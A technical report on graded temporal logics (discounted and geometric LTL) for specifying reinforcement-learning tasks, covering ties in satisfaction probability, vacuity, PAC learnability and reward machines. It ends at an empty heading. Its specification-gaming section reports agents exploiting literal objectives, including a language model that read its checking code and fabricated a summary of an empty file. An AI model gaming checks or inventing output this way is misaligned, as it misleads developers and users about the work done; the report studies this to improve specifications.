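# Graded temporal logics for specifying tasks: discounted LTL, geometric LTL and quality operators

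## What Boolean temporal logic requires and which differences it ignores

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about how a system behaves over time, such as "the robot eventually reaches its charger", "the lift never moves with its doors open" or "the server answers every request". It goes back to a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli, and engineers have long used it to check hardware and software designs against their requirements. More recently, researchers have used it to state tasks in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Rewards are awkward to write. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a warehouse robot that has to carry boxes without hitting anything. Its designer must decide when to give a reward, how heavily to penalize a collision relative to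 the reward for a delivery, and how often to give feedback. In temporal logic, the designer can state the same task in one line, as "eventually at the target, and always clear of obstacles".

Classical LTL is Boolean, so a behaviour either satisfies a formula or violates it. Graded temporal logics keep the same kind of formula but give each behaviour a number, usually between 0 and 1. In discounted LTL, the number falls with delay. Geometric LTL gives each temporal operator a time window that expires at random. Quality operators are functions, such as weighted averages, that let a designer rank different ways of satisfying a formula. Robustness measures a behaviour's margin over its requirements. Most of these logics respond to the same complaint about Boolean LTL, that it treats a behaviour that barely meets the formula the same as one that meets it as well as possible.

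### Traces, policies and operators

An LTL formula is true or false of a trace. The trace of a system's run is an infinite sequence of sets, where each set contains the atomic propositions that are true at one of the steps 0, 1, 2 and so on. An atomic proposition is a statement that is either true or false at any given step, such as req ("there is a request") or grant ("there is a grant").

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual model when outcomes depend on both chance and an agent's choices. It consists of states, actions, and a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may use memory and randomness. Fixing a policy determines a probability distribution over runs. A labelling function lists the propositions that are true in each state, which turns each run into a trace.

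LTL builds formulas from propositions using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and four temporal operators. The examples below for F, G and U are standard learning tasks that *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) restates in LTL.

- X φ ("next") holds if φ holds one step from now. X grant means that a grant comes at the very next step.
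- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds now or at some later step. In the mountain-car task, where a car has to get up a hill, F top is the whole assignment.
- G φ ("always") holds if φ holds now and at every later step. Balancing a pole on a cart is G ¬dropped.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds now or later and φ holds at every step before that. Crossing a grid to a goal without touching a bad square on the way is ¬bad U goal.

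Nesting the operators gives the logic its expressive power. For example, G(req → F grant) means that at every step, if there is a request, there is a grant at that step or later.

Boolean LTL can be written as arithmetic, with truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. Then "and" is the minimum of two values, "or" is the maximum, ¬x is 1 − x, and x → y is max(1 − x, y). F φ is the maximum of φ's values from the present step onward, and G φ is the minimum. For φ U ψ, each step i gives the minimum of ψ's value at i and all of φ's values before i, and the result is the largest of these minimums. *Formally Reasoning About Quality* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2016) shows that this arithmetic reproduces LTL exactly as long as every value is 0 or 1. This only changes the notation of the Boolean logic, but graded logics can build on it by changing the functions or allowing values between 0 and 1.

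F sets no deadline, so a grant at step one billion satisfies F grant just as a grant at step 1 does. No finite wait violates F grant, because the grant may still come. A single step where q is false permanently violates G q, and no finite number of steps where q holds is enough to establish it.

### Satisfaction probability and its ties

To give an agent an objective to maximise, researchers score each trace 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not. The average score over the traces that a policy generates is the policy's satisfaction probability. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from LTL formulas, defines the optimal policy as the one that maximises this probability, and so do Jothimurugan and colleagues. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) stresses that this objective is hard to learn from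 samples when the transition probabilities are unknown, but the ties described below would remain even if learning were easy.

Jothimurugan and colleagues give an example in which the task is "eventually reach the target". From the start state, action a1 leads straight to the target with probability 0.5 and otherwise to a dead end. Action a2 leads to a waiting state, from which the agent moves to the target with probability ε at each step and otherwise stays put. Action a1 satisfies the task with probability 0.5, while a2 satisfies it with probability 1 for any ε above zero, because the agent eventually reaches the target. Reaching it through a2 takes 3 steps on average with ε = 0.5 and 1,001 with ε = 0.001 (own arithmetic). If one environment offered both waiting states behind two different actions, a learner that maximises satisfaction probability would have no reason to prefer the shorter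 wait. It would also choose the 1,001-step route over an action that reaches the target immediately with probability 0.999 and otherwise fails.

Two behaviours with the same score are tied. The Boolean objective produces ties because every satisfying trace contributes exactly 1 to the average. All policies that satisfy the formula with probability 1 are therefore optimal, however much they differ in speed, effort or tidiness. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) defines the set of all policies that reach the highest possible satisfaction probability, then uses a separate cost, such as time or energy, to choose among them.

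Boolean semantics also gives every violation the same value. Littman and colleagues consider an agent that can either pass through a bad state for one step and then reach the goal, or take a route that avoids bad states with probability 1 − p but otherwise leaves it stuck in one forever. Under ¬bad U goal, both kinds of violation count as 0, so the first action scores 0 and the second scores 1 − p, which is better for every p below 1. At p = 0.99, the agent accepts permanent failure in 99 runs out of 100 to avoid one certain step in a bad state. That is right for some bad states but clearly wrong for scuffing a wall, and the formula does not distinguish the two cases.

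### Vacuous satisfaction

A conditional formula can hold because its condition never comes up. If no request ever arrives, G(req → F grant) is true regardless of how the server would have responded to one. This is called vacuous satisfaction. Beer and colleagues, who first treated the problem formally, reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that a vacuous pass always revealed a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) restates their definition as a substitution test, in which a formula is satisfied vacuously if some part of it can be replaced with any other formula without changing the verdict. For example, replacing "F grant" with "false" leaves G(req → F grant) true on a trace without requests but makes it false on a trace with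 one.

A formula that requires a response to some event also holds vacuously if the event never occurs. Boolean satisfaction does not distinguish the two cases, so a learner may adopt the behavior that avoids the event. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, trained agents on FrozenLake, a small grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The formula, interpreted over finite episodes, also required that stepping on a square called act be followed eventually by a visit to a square called reset. One eight-move path to the goal visits both squares, and another avoids act. Both satisfy the formula with probability 1 and earn the same task reward.

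Over 50 training runs with a reward only for satisfying the formula, the trained policies left the reset clause unused more than comparably successful policies did, by an average of 0.237 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.145 to 0.325). With an extra reward for progress toward satisfaction, the difference was −0.165. Bacchiani proves that the two rewards have the same optimal policies, so the gap must come from which of the equally optimal policies training reaches. On Taxi, a pickup-and-delivery grid with an added maintenance obligation, every trained agent avoided the situation that triggers the obligation. These results come from a single-author preprint on very small environments, and the FrozenLake result rests on one grid, although it held under different reward scales and with a second learning algorithm. Regardless of the experiments, any policy that guarantees G ¬req (no requests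 ever) is automatically optimal for G(req → F grant).

### Specification gaming

Krakovna and colleagues gave specification gaming its standard definition in 2020. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) words it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. A common example, retold in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), is an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It scored more points by circling, collecting power-ups and crashing into other boats than by finishing the race. Language models do this too. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count an action as gaming if it scores highly on the evaluation but developers or users did not intend it. In one of their eight settings, a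 model has to summarise a set of articles, one of which is an empty file, and the checking code checks only that each answer exists and has the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking code and then made up a summary. All the frontier models they tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings.

Vacuous satisfaction and specification gaming overlap but are not the same. A server that gets no calls on a quiet night satisfies its formula vacuously and has done nothing wrong, but one that blocks the line so that no calls arrive is gaming the specification.

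### Seven traces

Seven short behaviours are enough to compare the Boolean logic with the graded ones. Five concern "every request eventually gets a grant" and two concern "reach p and always keep q". The traces contain no requests or grants beyond those listed.

| Trace | What happens | Formula | Boolean value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPT | request at step 0, grant at step 1 | G(req → F grant) | 1 |
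| LATE | request at step 0, grant at step 20 | G(req → F grant) | 1 |
| IDLE | no request ever | G(req → F grant) | 1 |
| DROPPED | request at step 0, no grant ever | G(req → F grant) | 0 |
| LATE-DROPPED | request at step 30, no grant ever | G(req → F grant) | 0 |
| SLOW-SAFE | p first at step 20, q at every step | F p ∧ G q | 1 |
| FAST-UNSAFE | p first at step 5, q first fails at step 10 | F p ∧ G q | 0 |

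The verdicts follow from the definitions. In PROMPT and LATE, the only request is at step 0, and a grant follows it. In IDLE, the condition is false at every step, so the implication is true at every step. In DROPPED and LATE-DROPPED, the implication fails at one step, which is enough to make G false. FAST-UNSAFE gets 1 for F p and 0 for G q, so their minimum is 0.

The choice of formula matters in that last case. FAST-UNSAFE would satisfy q U p, because q holds until p does and fails only five steps later. G q requires q to hold forever, including long after the task is done.

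### Three tests for a graded logic

A score should separate the behaviours that the designer wants separated. For a formula very similar to the request formula, Almagor and colleagues argue that soon and late responses should score differently, and that cases with no request should score differently from both. Boolean LTL does not make these distinctions, since it gives PROMPT, LATE and IDLE the same score of 1. Few would dispute that PROMPT should score higher than LATE, but the right score for IDLE depends on where requests come from. If customers send them, the agent is not responsible for their absence, and IDLE perhaps deserves a 1. If the agent can influence whether requests arrive, a score of 1 gives it a reason to prevent them. It is also unclear whether a designer would want different scores for DROPPED and LATE-DROPPED, since each loses exactly one request and they differ only in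 when.

A logic passes the ranking test if it scores every satisfying behaviour above every violating one. Boolean LTL always passes because it assigns 1 to satisfying behaviours and 0 to violating ones. A graded logic can fail, because a poor satisfying behaviour may score lower than a violating behaviour with some merits. The pairs to check for this are LATE against LATE-DROPPED and SLOW-SAFE against FAST-UNSAFE.

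The last test, the gaming test, is whether an agent can raise its score without doing the task better. Under Boolean LTL, it can. Suppose a server must grant every request. It receives one request per run, and a bad connection limits it to granting that request in 90% of runs, so its satisfaction probability is 0.9. A policy that closes the intake before any request can register serves nobody but scores 1, because there is no request to grant.

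## Discounted LTL, where the value falls with delay

PROMPT and LATE tie under Boolean LTL because "eventually" ignores the length of the wait. Discounted LTL multiplies the value of an event by a factor that shrinks with each step of delay. *Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) gave the definition that later papers build on. Without discounting, a designer can partly account for delay by using repeated X operators to state deadlines such as "within 5 steps" and "within 20 steps", and giving the later deadline a lower value. Almagor and colleagues object that this divides the future into finitely many zones, while near and far are matters of degree. With those two deadlines, waits of 6 and 19 steps would get the same value, and a wait of 21 would get none.

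### Discounting functions and the discounted until

A discounting function η assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each delay i, counted in steps from 0. It must strictly decrease and approach 0. The usual choice is exponential, η(i) = λ^i for some λ between 0 and 1, which removes the same fraction of the value at every step. Another is η(i) = 1/(i+1), which falls quickly at first and slowly later. With λ = 0.9, the exponential is 0.12 after 20 steps and 0.00003 after 100, while 1/(i+1) is 0.05 after 20 steps and 0.01 after 100 (own arithmetic).

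The logic keeps all of LTL's operators, with the min-and-max arithmetic of the Boolean case now applied to values between 0 and 1. X φ takes the value of φ one step later, with no discount. The addition is a discounted until for each discounting function the designer wants. Write φ_i for the value of φ on the part of the trace that starts at step i. Then φ U_η ψ has the value

sup over i of min(η(i)·ψ_i, η(0)·φ_0, …, η(i−1)·φ_{i−1}).

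Without the η factors, this is the ordinary until.

The supremum, "sup", is the largest of the values, or the limit they approach if none of them is largest.

F_η φ abbreviates true U_η φ. Since "true" has value 1 at every step, the terms for the earlier steps are η(0), …, η(i−1). All of them exceed η(i), so none can be the minimum, and the value of F_η φ is the supremum of η(i)·φ_i, where φ_i is the value of φ at step i. G_η φ abbreviates ¬F_η ¬φ, and its value is the lowest value of 1 − η(i)·(1 − φ_i) over all steps, so the same shortfall in φ lowers the value less the later it occurs.

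On the left side of a discounted until, a drop in φ's value lowers the result more the later it occurs, because the definition multiplies φ's values by η before taking the minimum. Take λ = 0.9, let ψ hold only at step 6, and let φ have value 1 before that except for a single step at 0.5. If that step is step 0, the until has value 0.5. If it is step 5, the value is 0.9^5 × 0.5, or 0.30 (own arithmetic). This only matters when φ has intermediate values. With plain propositions on both sides, the value is η(i) for the first step i at which ψ holds, provided φ held at every step before it. *Discounting in Strategy Logic* (Mittelmann, Murano and Perrussel, 2023) uses such a formula for an agent that books flights. The ticket price has to stay under a limit until the agent has booked, and a later booking is worth less.

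Discounted and undiscounted operators can appear in the same formula. Almagor and colleagues give the example of a disk that randomly loses bits and a repair procedure that does more harm than good if it stops early. Their formula is G F_η(init ∧ ¬F_μ terminate), where the discounting function η applies to the wait until the next repair and μ to the time until that repair ends. The value is higher when repairs start often and run for long. Because the outer G is undiscounted, a long gap between repairs lowers the value as much in the disk's tenth year as in its first.

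Discounting in temporal logic is about a decade older than this definition. In 2003, Luca de Alfaro and colleagues added it to the μ-calculus, a very expressive logic that defines properties by repeated iteration, and multiplied the value by a factor at each iteration. They later added discounting and weighted averages to CTL, a logic that describes the tree of possible futures instead of a single trace. Eleni Mandrali's version of discounted LTL (2012) is closer to this definition, but it takes a discounted sum along the trace. Almagor and colleagues take a maximum, so F_η p depends only on the first time p occurs.

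### Strict discounting

Alur and colleagues restricted the logic in 2023 to use it for learning in MDPs. They removed the undiscounted operators, made all discounting exponential, and gave every temporal operator, including X, a factor λ strictly below 1. The value of X_λ φ is λ times the value of φ one step later. Operators in the same formula may have different factors. If they all share one, the discounting is uniform.

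Some LTL equivalences fail under these rules. In LTL, "not next p" and "next not p" mean the same thing, but with λ = 0.9 and p false at step 1, ¬X_λ p has value 1 and X_λ ¬p has value 0.9.

More importantly, strict discounting cannot express a requirement that counts equally at every step. The 2014 logic contains LTL as a special case, so a designer can write G(req → F_λ grant) with an ordinary G and discount only the wait for each grant. In the strict logic G has to be G_λ, so a request at step 30 that is never granted lowers the value much less than one at step 0. Almagor and colleagues had already criticised Mandrali's logic for having no undiscounted operators. Alur and colleagues accept the restriction because their learning results depend on it.

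### Values of the common formulas

If p first becomes true at step n, F_λ p is λ^n, the largest λ^i over the steps i where p holds. If p never holds, F_λ p is 0. G_λ p is 1 − F_λ ¬p, so it is 1 − λ^n if p first fails at step n and 1 if p never fails. At λ = 0.9, G_λ p is 0 if p first fails at step 0, 0.52 at step 7 and 0.99 at step 44 (own arithmetic). An agent that cannot avoid failing therefore has a reason to delay failure, which it does not have under Boolean LTL.

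F_λ1 G_λ2 p grades "eventually p holds forever", with a separate discount factor for each operator. Suppose p holds for a block of m consecutive steps starting at step n. At step n, G_λ2 p has value 1 − λ2^m, and F_λ1 multiplies this by λ1^n, so the block has value λ1^n(1 − λ2^m). Counting from a later step in the block lowers both terms. The value of the trace is that of its best block, so λ1 sets how much an early start matters and λ2 sets how much length matters. With both discount factors at 0.9, a trace where p holds only for the first five steps has value 0.41, while one where p holds only from step 10 onward has value 0.35 (own arithmetic), even though only the second trace satisfies F G p.

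The recurring version, G_λ1 F_λ2 p, is the negation of F_λ1 G_λ2 ¬p. Its value is 1 minus the largest penalty for any gap, meaning a block of steps without p. If p holds at steps 0, 5, 10 and so on, the gap with the largest penalty starts at step 1 and lasts four steps. With λ1 = λ2 = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9 × (1 − 0.9^4) = 0.31, so the trace's value is 0.69 (own arithmetic).

### Scores of the request traces

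In the request formula, the implication req → F_λ grant has value 1 at every step without a request. At a step with a request, its value is λ^d, where d is the wait for the grant, or 0 if no grant ever comes. An undiscounted G takes the lowest of these values. G_λ also takes the lowest, but first multiplies each value's shortfall from 1 by λ^i, where i is the step. The table gives both versions at λ = 0.9, calculated for this report.

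| Trace | G_λ(req → F_λ grant), strict | G(req → F_λ grant), undiscounted G |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPT (request at 0, grant at 1) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| LATE (request at 0, grant at 20) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| IDLE (no request) | 1 | 1 |
| DROPPED (request at 0, no grant) | 0 | 0 |
| LATE-DROPPED (request at 30, no grant) | 0.96 | 0 |

Only LATE-DROPPED differs. Its implication has value 0 at step 30, and G_λ turns that into 1 − 0.9^30 = 0.96.

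### Why a discounted task is learnable

A class of tasks is PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if an algorithm can, with high probability, find a near-optimal policy for any task in the class from a number of samples bounded in advance. In the version that Alur and colleagues use, the bound limits how many of the learner's successive policies can be worse than optimal by more than a tolerance ε. The bound may depend on the size of the MDP, the length of the formula, ε and the allowed probability of failure, but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner does not know them.

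LTL fails this test on a very small example. The system starts in a safe state, and the task is to stay safe forever. Each of the two actions, a1 and a2, either keeps the system safe or moves it into a trap with no exit. In one scenario, a1 is always safe and a2 leads to the trap with a small probability δ at each use. In the other scenario, the two are swapped. The best policy always takes the safe action and satisfies the formula with probability 1. An agent that keeps using the risky action is certain to enter the trap eventually, however small δ is.

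Suppose the learner tries each action a million times and δ is one in a billion. In 99.9% of cases it sees no slip (own arithmetic), so it gets the same data in both scenarios and has to output the same policy. That policy cannot be near-optimal in both, because any endless sequence of actions uses a1 or a2 infinitely often, and the system is then bound to fail in the scenario where that action is the risky one. More samples do not help, because for any number fixed in advance there is a δ too small for the learner to notice. Jothimurugan and colleagues note in their 2025 tutorial that the same argument rules out any bound, however large, even for a formula as simple as "eventually reach the goal".

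With discounting, G_λ safe has value 1 − λ^k if the system leaves the safe state after k steps, so a slip in the far future barely lowers the value. If the risky action has probability δ of causing a slip at each step, always taking it gives an expected value of (1 − λ)/(1 − λ + λδ). At λ = 0.99, that is within 0.01 of the maximum value of 1 whenever δ is below about 1 in 9,800 (own arithmetic). The learner can ignore slips rarer than that, and it can calculate in advance how large a sample it needs to detect more frequent ones.

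Alur and colleagues prove that every strictly discounted formula is PAC learnable. The argument goes as follows.

1. An operator that looks i steps ahead multiplies what it finds by λ^i, so two traces that agree for long enough have nearly the same value. If λ is the largest factor in the formula, they differ by at most ε once they agree up to step T, where T ≥ log ε / log λ.
2. Unroll the MDP into one that lasts T steps and whose states also record every set of propositions seen so far.
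3. At the end, pay a reward equal to the formula's value on the recorded history, counting everything after the end as 0.
4. Run an existing PAC algorithm for finite-horizon problems. An ε-optimal policy for the unrolled MDP is 2ε-optimal for the original one.

For ε = 0.01, T is 44 steps at λ = 0.9, 459 at λ = 0.99 and 4,603 at λ = 0.999 (own arithmetic). The result proves that learning is possible but is hardly a practical method, because even a single proposition gives 2^459 possible histories of 459 steps, roughly 10^138.

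The guarantee also depends on giving late failures little weight. With λ = 0.99 and a slip probability of 1 in 10,000, always choosing the risky action scores 0.99, although the system falls into the trap after 10,000 steps on average and the probability of staying safe forever is 0. A designer who means "never" has to move λ close to 1, which lengthens the horizon, so learning takes more samples. The theorem does not cover the 2014 logic in general, because that logic includes ordinary LTL, for which no PAC algorithm exists.

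Guarantees for undiscounted LTL require either simpler formulas or extra knowledge of the environment. Jothimurugan and colleagues report that PAC learning without extra knowledge is possible only for formulas whose truth is always settled within some fixed number of steps. The extra knowledge can be a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities, or a map of which transitions are possible. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2024) prove in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* that their algorithm needs a number of samples polynomial in the relevant parameters. The tutorial lists this among the results that need an added assumption, in this case about the MDP's mixing time, which is roughly how long the system takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. A designer who has such knowledge can make learning possible without discounting.

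### What optimal policies look like

Discounting breaks ties between fast and slow routes, and it also changes which risks are worth taking. In the earlier choice between a1, a coin flip, and a2, the sure route through a waiting state, a1 is worth 0.495 under F_0.99 target. Action a2 is worth 0.97 if the chance of leaving the waiting state is 0.5 per step, but only 0.09 if it is 0.001 (own arithmetic). In the second case the agent prefers the coin flip to a slow but certain success. Jothimurugan and colleagues use this MDP to show why no discounted reward function can replace LTL in general. Whatever the discount factor, a long enough wait makes the sure route worth less than the coin flip, so discounted LTL ranks the two actions differently from LTL.

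An optimal policy may also have to count steps. Alur and colleagues consider G_λ p ∧ F_λ ¬p, which requires p to hold always and also to fail at some point. In Boolean LTL this is a contradiction, so every trace scores 0. In discounted LTL, a trace where p first fails at step k has value min(1 − λ^k, λ^k). The best k brings λ^k as close as possible to one half, which takes 7 steps at λ = 0.9 and 69 at λ = 0.99 (own arithmetic). If the agent stays in one state where p holds until it decides to leave, it needs a counter that reaches k, which grows as λ approaches 1.

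With several discount factors, no finite counter is enough. The proof uses an MDP with three states: a starting state that the system leaves at a random time, a state where p1 holds and the agent stays as long as it likes, and a final state where p2 holds forever. The formula is F_λ1 G_λ2 p1 ∧ F_λ2 p2 with λ1 < λ2, so it rewards both a long stay in the p1 state and an early arrival at p2. If the system spends k0 steps in the starting state and the agent then spends k1 steps in the p1 state, the run has value

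min( λ1^k0 · (1 − λ2^k1), λ2^(k0 + k1) ).

A longer stay raises the left term and lowers the right one, so the best k1 is close to the point where they are equal, which is where λ2^k1 = 1 / ((λ2/λ1)^k0 + 1). Because λ2/λ1 is greater than 1, the best k1 grows with k0 without limit. With λ1 = 0.8 and λ2 = 0.9, the agent should stay in the p1 state for 7 steps when k0 is 1, 13 when k0 is 10 and 55 when k0 is 50 (own arithmetic). The agent has to remember k0 exactly, and k0 can be arbitrarily large. Any policy with finite memory picks the wrong k1 for some k0 that occurs with positive probability, so it is not optimal.

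For any ε there is a finite-memory policy within ε of the optimum, and for a known MDP the T-step unrolling gives a way to compute one. After a start of 50 steps, the whole run has a value of about 0.000014 even if the agent acts optimally. Infinite memory matters for computing the exact optimum, which Alur and colleagues listed as an open problem for formulas with mixed discount factors, even when the MDP is known.

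Uniform discounting removes this difficulty. If λ1 = λ2, the ratio is 1, so the random k0 drops out of the equation and the agent should always aim for λ^k1 = 1/2. More generally, Alur and colleagues prove that every uniformly discounted formula has an optimal policy with finite memory, and give an algorithm for finding it.

### From a formula to a reward machine

The proof translates the formula into a reward machine, a finite automaton that reads the trace one step at a time and outputs a reward c_t on each transition. On every trace, the discounted total c_0 + λc_1 + λ²c_2 + … equals the formula's value. The agent acts in a combined MDP, whose states pair a state of the environment with a state of the machine, which serves as the agent's memory. Standard methods such as policy iteration can solve this MDP, and if the transition probabilities are unknown, any reinforcement learning algorithm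 for discounted reward can learn in it.

The translation builds the machine from the inside of the formula outwards, and every reward lies between 0 and 1 − λ.

For an atom p, the machine checks whether p is in the first set of propositions. If it is, the machine gives a reward of 1 − λ on that step and every later one, for a discounted total of (1 − λ)(1 + λ + λ² + …) = 1. Otherwise, the reward is always 0. At λ = 0.9, an agent whose trace starts with p receives a reward of 0.1 per step forever.

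Negation replaces each reward c with (1 − λ) − c. A constant reward of 1 − λ has a discounted sum of 1, so the new total is 1 minus the old one.

The machine for "next φ" starts in a new state that adds 0 to the total and moves to the machine for φ at the following step. This one-step delay multiplies the total by λ.

The machine for the disjunction φ ∨ ψ must give a total discounted reward equal to the larger of the totals for φ and ψ, without knowing in advance which will be larger. It runs the machines for φ and ψ side by side and stores ζ, which after n steps is φ's total so far minus ψ's, divided by λ^n. If the two machines give rewards r1 and r2 on the next step, ζ becomes (r1 − r2 + ζ)/λ. The combined machine gives the same reward as whichever machine has the larger total. When the lead changes, it gives the new leader's reward minus the scaled gap that the new leader had to close,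 which keeps its running total equal to the larger of the two.

After n steps, neither component can add more than λ^n to its total. So once ζ reaches 1 or −1, the trailing component can never catch up, and the combined machine drops it. For example, let λ = 0.9 and consider p ∨ X_λ q on a trace where p is false at step 0 and q is true at step 1. The machine for p outputs 0 at every step, and the machine for X_λ q outputs 0.1 per step from step 1. After seven outputs of 0.1, ζ passes −1 and the combined machine drops the machine for p. The total is 0.9, as the semantics requires (own arithmetic).

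The gap ζ is a real number, but it takes only finitely many values, so the machine has finitely many states. This holds because every stage of the construction ensures that all rewards within any loop of a machine are the same, either 0 or 1 − λ. Once both components are in loops, their rewards are either equal or differ by a fixed 1 − λ. If they differ, the gap reaches 1 or −1 after finitely many steps. If they are equal, a gap of 0 stays at 0, and dividing by λ at each step makes any other gap grow until it reaches 1 or −1. The construction also needs uniform discounting, because a single scaled gap can only compare two totals that shrink at the same rate.

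**Eventually.** F_λ φ is equivalent to the infinite disjunction φ ∨ X_λ φ ∨ X_λ X_λ φ ∨ …, so the machine for F_λ φ starts a copy of φ's machine at every step and stores how far each copy is behind the best total so far. It drops a copy once that copy cannot catch up. It starts no more copies once the best total is at least λ^n at step n, because a copy started at step n can total at most λ^n.

For F_λ p, copies that start before p occurs contribute nothing. If p first holds at step n, the copy that starts there adds 1 − λ at each step from then on, for a discounted total of λ^n. Two states would be enough for this formula, one to wait for p and one to add the 1 − λ. At λ = 0.9, the general construction keeps starting copies for another seven steps before it can rule them out (own arithmetic). The until operator needs two levels of the same tracking, a minimum inside a maximum. The method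 produces correct, finite machines but does not aim to make them small.

Alur and colleagues compare the three kinds of specification:

| Specification | Memory that an optimal policy needs | Exact optimum in a known MDP | PAC learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | finite | algorithm exists | impossible |
| Discounted LTL, mixed factors | infinite in some cases | open in 2023 | possible |
| Discounted LTL, one shared factor | finite | algorithm exists | possible |

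### Model checking and later work

Almagor and colleagues wanted to check finished designs, using models without probabilities. A Kripke structure is a finite graph of states labelled with propositions, and its value for a formula is the lowest value over all its paths. Model checking decides whether this lowest value reaches a threshold v. Discounting makes the problem manageable even though a formula can have infinitely many values. At λ = 0.9, F_λ p has a value above 0.1 exactly when p occurs within 21 steps (own arithmetic), so the threshold turns a graded requirement into a deadline. Nakagawa and Hasuo (2014), in *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting*, call this cut-off an event horizon.

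For exponential discounting, the problem is PSPACE-complete, like ordinary LTL model checking, which means that it is among the hardest problems solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. If a formula may also average the values of two subformulas, no algorithm can decide in general whether every trace scores above a given threshold, whatever the discounting functions. Almagor and colleagues prove this by encoding programs with two counters, for which the halting problem is undecidable. The average of F_λ p and ¬F_λ q is exactly one half only if p and q first occur at the same step, so averaging lets a formula test two unbounded delays for equality. De Alfaro and colleagues' discounted CTL has both discounting and averages, yet its model checking takes only polynomial time, because CTL can express less about a single path.

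Finding a good path is a separate problem from checking the worst one, and a best path may not exist. Suppose a system can make p true at any step, and the formula is F p ∧ G_λ ¬p with an ordinary F. A path where p first occurs at step n has value 1 − λ^n, which approaches 1 as n grows, but a path where p never occurs has value 0. Nakagawa and Hasuo therefore look for a path whose value is within a chosen margin of the optimum. Their algorithm works even for formulas with averages, where exact checking is impossible. It applies to Kripke structures, where the agent controls every transition, but not to MDPs.

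The question about mixed discount factors appears to remain open. The 2025 tutorial by Jothimurugan and colleagues, who include Alur, cites only the 2023 paper for discounted LTL. *Categorizer Automata for Discounted-Sum Payoffs* (2026), which studies a related problem, also assumes a single factor. It considers agents that maximise the expected utility of a discounted sum of rewards, where the utility need not be proportional to the sum. For a broad class of utility functions, it gives algorithms whose running time is polynomial in the size of the numbers involved, and it proves that the problem is PSPACE-hard. Its discount factor is a whole number d of at least 2 that divides the reward at each step, which corresponds to a λ of one half or less. A system with several agents can also need more than one factor because some agents may be more patient than others. The logic of Mittelmann and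 colleagues allows each agent its own discounting function and can state that a set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could do better by changing its strategy alone. Their games are deterministic, so their work does not settle the question for MDPs.

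## Geometric LTL, whose operators expire at random

Geometric LTL, which Littman and colleagues proposed in 2017, also makes late success worth less than early success, but it uses random expiration instead of a discount. Each temporal operator has a time window that closes with a fixed probability μ at every step. F_μ p holds if p occurs before the window closes, and G_μ q holds if q stays true until the window closes. φ U_μ ψ holds if ψ occurs before the window closes and φ holds until ψ occurs. The logic is named for the geometric distribution of window lengths. At μ = 0.1, a window covers ten steps on average, but one window in ten covers only the first step (own arithmetic).

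The score of a policy is the probability that its run satisfies the formula, where both the environment and the windows are random. A single trace also has a score, which is the probability that it satisfies the formula when only the windows are random.

The 2017 paper uses μ in two ways. In its transition tables, μ is the chance that a window closes at each step, but in an earlier passage about staying in a good state, it is the chance that the window stays open, so the 0.9 there corresponds to 0.1 in the tables. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) follows the tables, so F_0.1 goal requires reaching the goal within a window that has a 0.1 chance of closing at each step. This report uses that meaning from here on.

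### A task that a penalty cannot express

Littman and colleagues compare a task specification to a program, with the reward function as the program, the environment as its input and the policy as its output. The same program should work on every input, and they argue that rewards fail this requirement. Their example is the earlier choice between a1, which crosses a bad state once on the way to the goal, and a2, where the agent may slip, with probability p, and get stuck in a bad state forever. An agent that has to reach the goal without touching a bad state should take a2.

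Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 at the goal and −r for every step in a bad state, with rewards discounted by γ = 0.8 per step. Action a1 earns γ² − γr. Action a2 earns (1 − p)γ² − pγr/(1 − γ), because a stuck agent pays the penalty at every later step. Rearranging, a2 is better only if

r · (1 − p/(1 − γ)) > pγ.

With p = 0.1, any penalty r above 0.16 is enough. With p = 0.3, the bracket equals −0.5, so raising the penalty only makes a2 look worse, and no positive r works. The inequality holds for r below −0.48, but that rewards the agent for reaching bad states, which Littman and colleagues expect to cause other problems.

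The bracket is negative whenever p is greater than 1 − γ, so a designer could fix this case by discounting more steeply. At γ = 0.6, for example, any penalty above 0.72 works. But the right γ depends on the slip probability, which the designer may not know and which differs between environments. At γ = 0.99, a penalty already fails at p = 0.01 (own arithmetic).

The reward adds up discounted visits to bad states, but the task depends only on whether the agent visits any. Under ¬bad U_μ goal, a1 scores 0 and a2 scores (1 − p)(1 − μ)², which is 0.57 at p = 0.3 and μ = 0.1 (own arithmetic). So a2 is better for every p below 1. The paper's statement of this conclusion has a1 instead, evidently by mistake.

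A reward that depends on the agent's history could still work, because it could penalize only the first bad state. No single penalty attached to the environment's states can do that. Littman and colleagues use the formula to keep track of the necessary history, then turn the result back into a reward.

### Building the specification MDP

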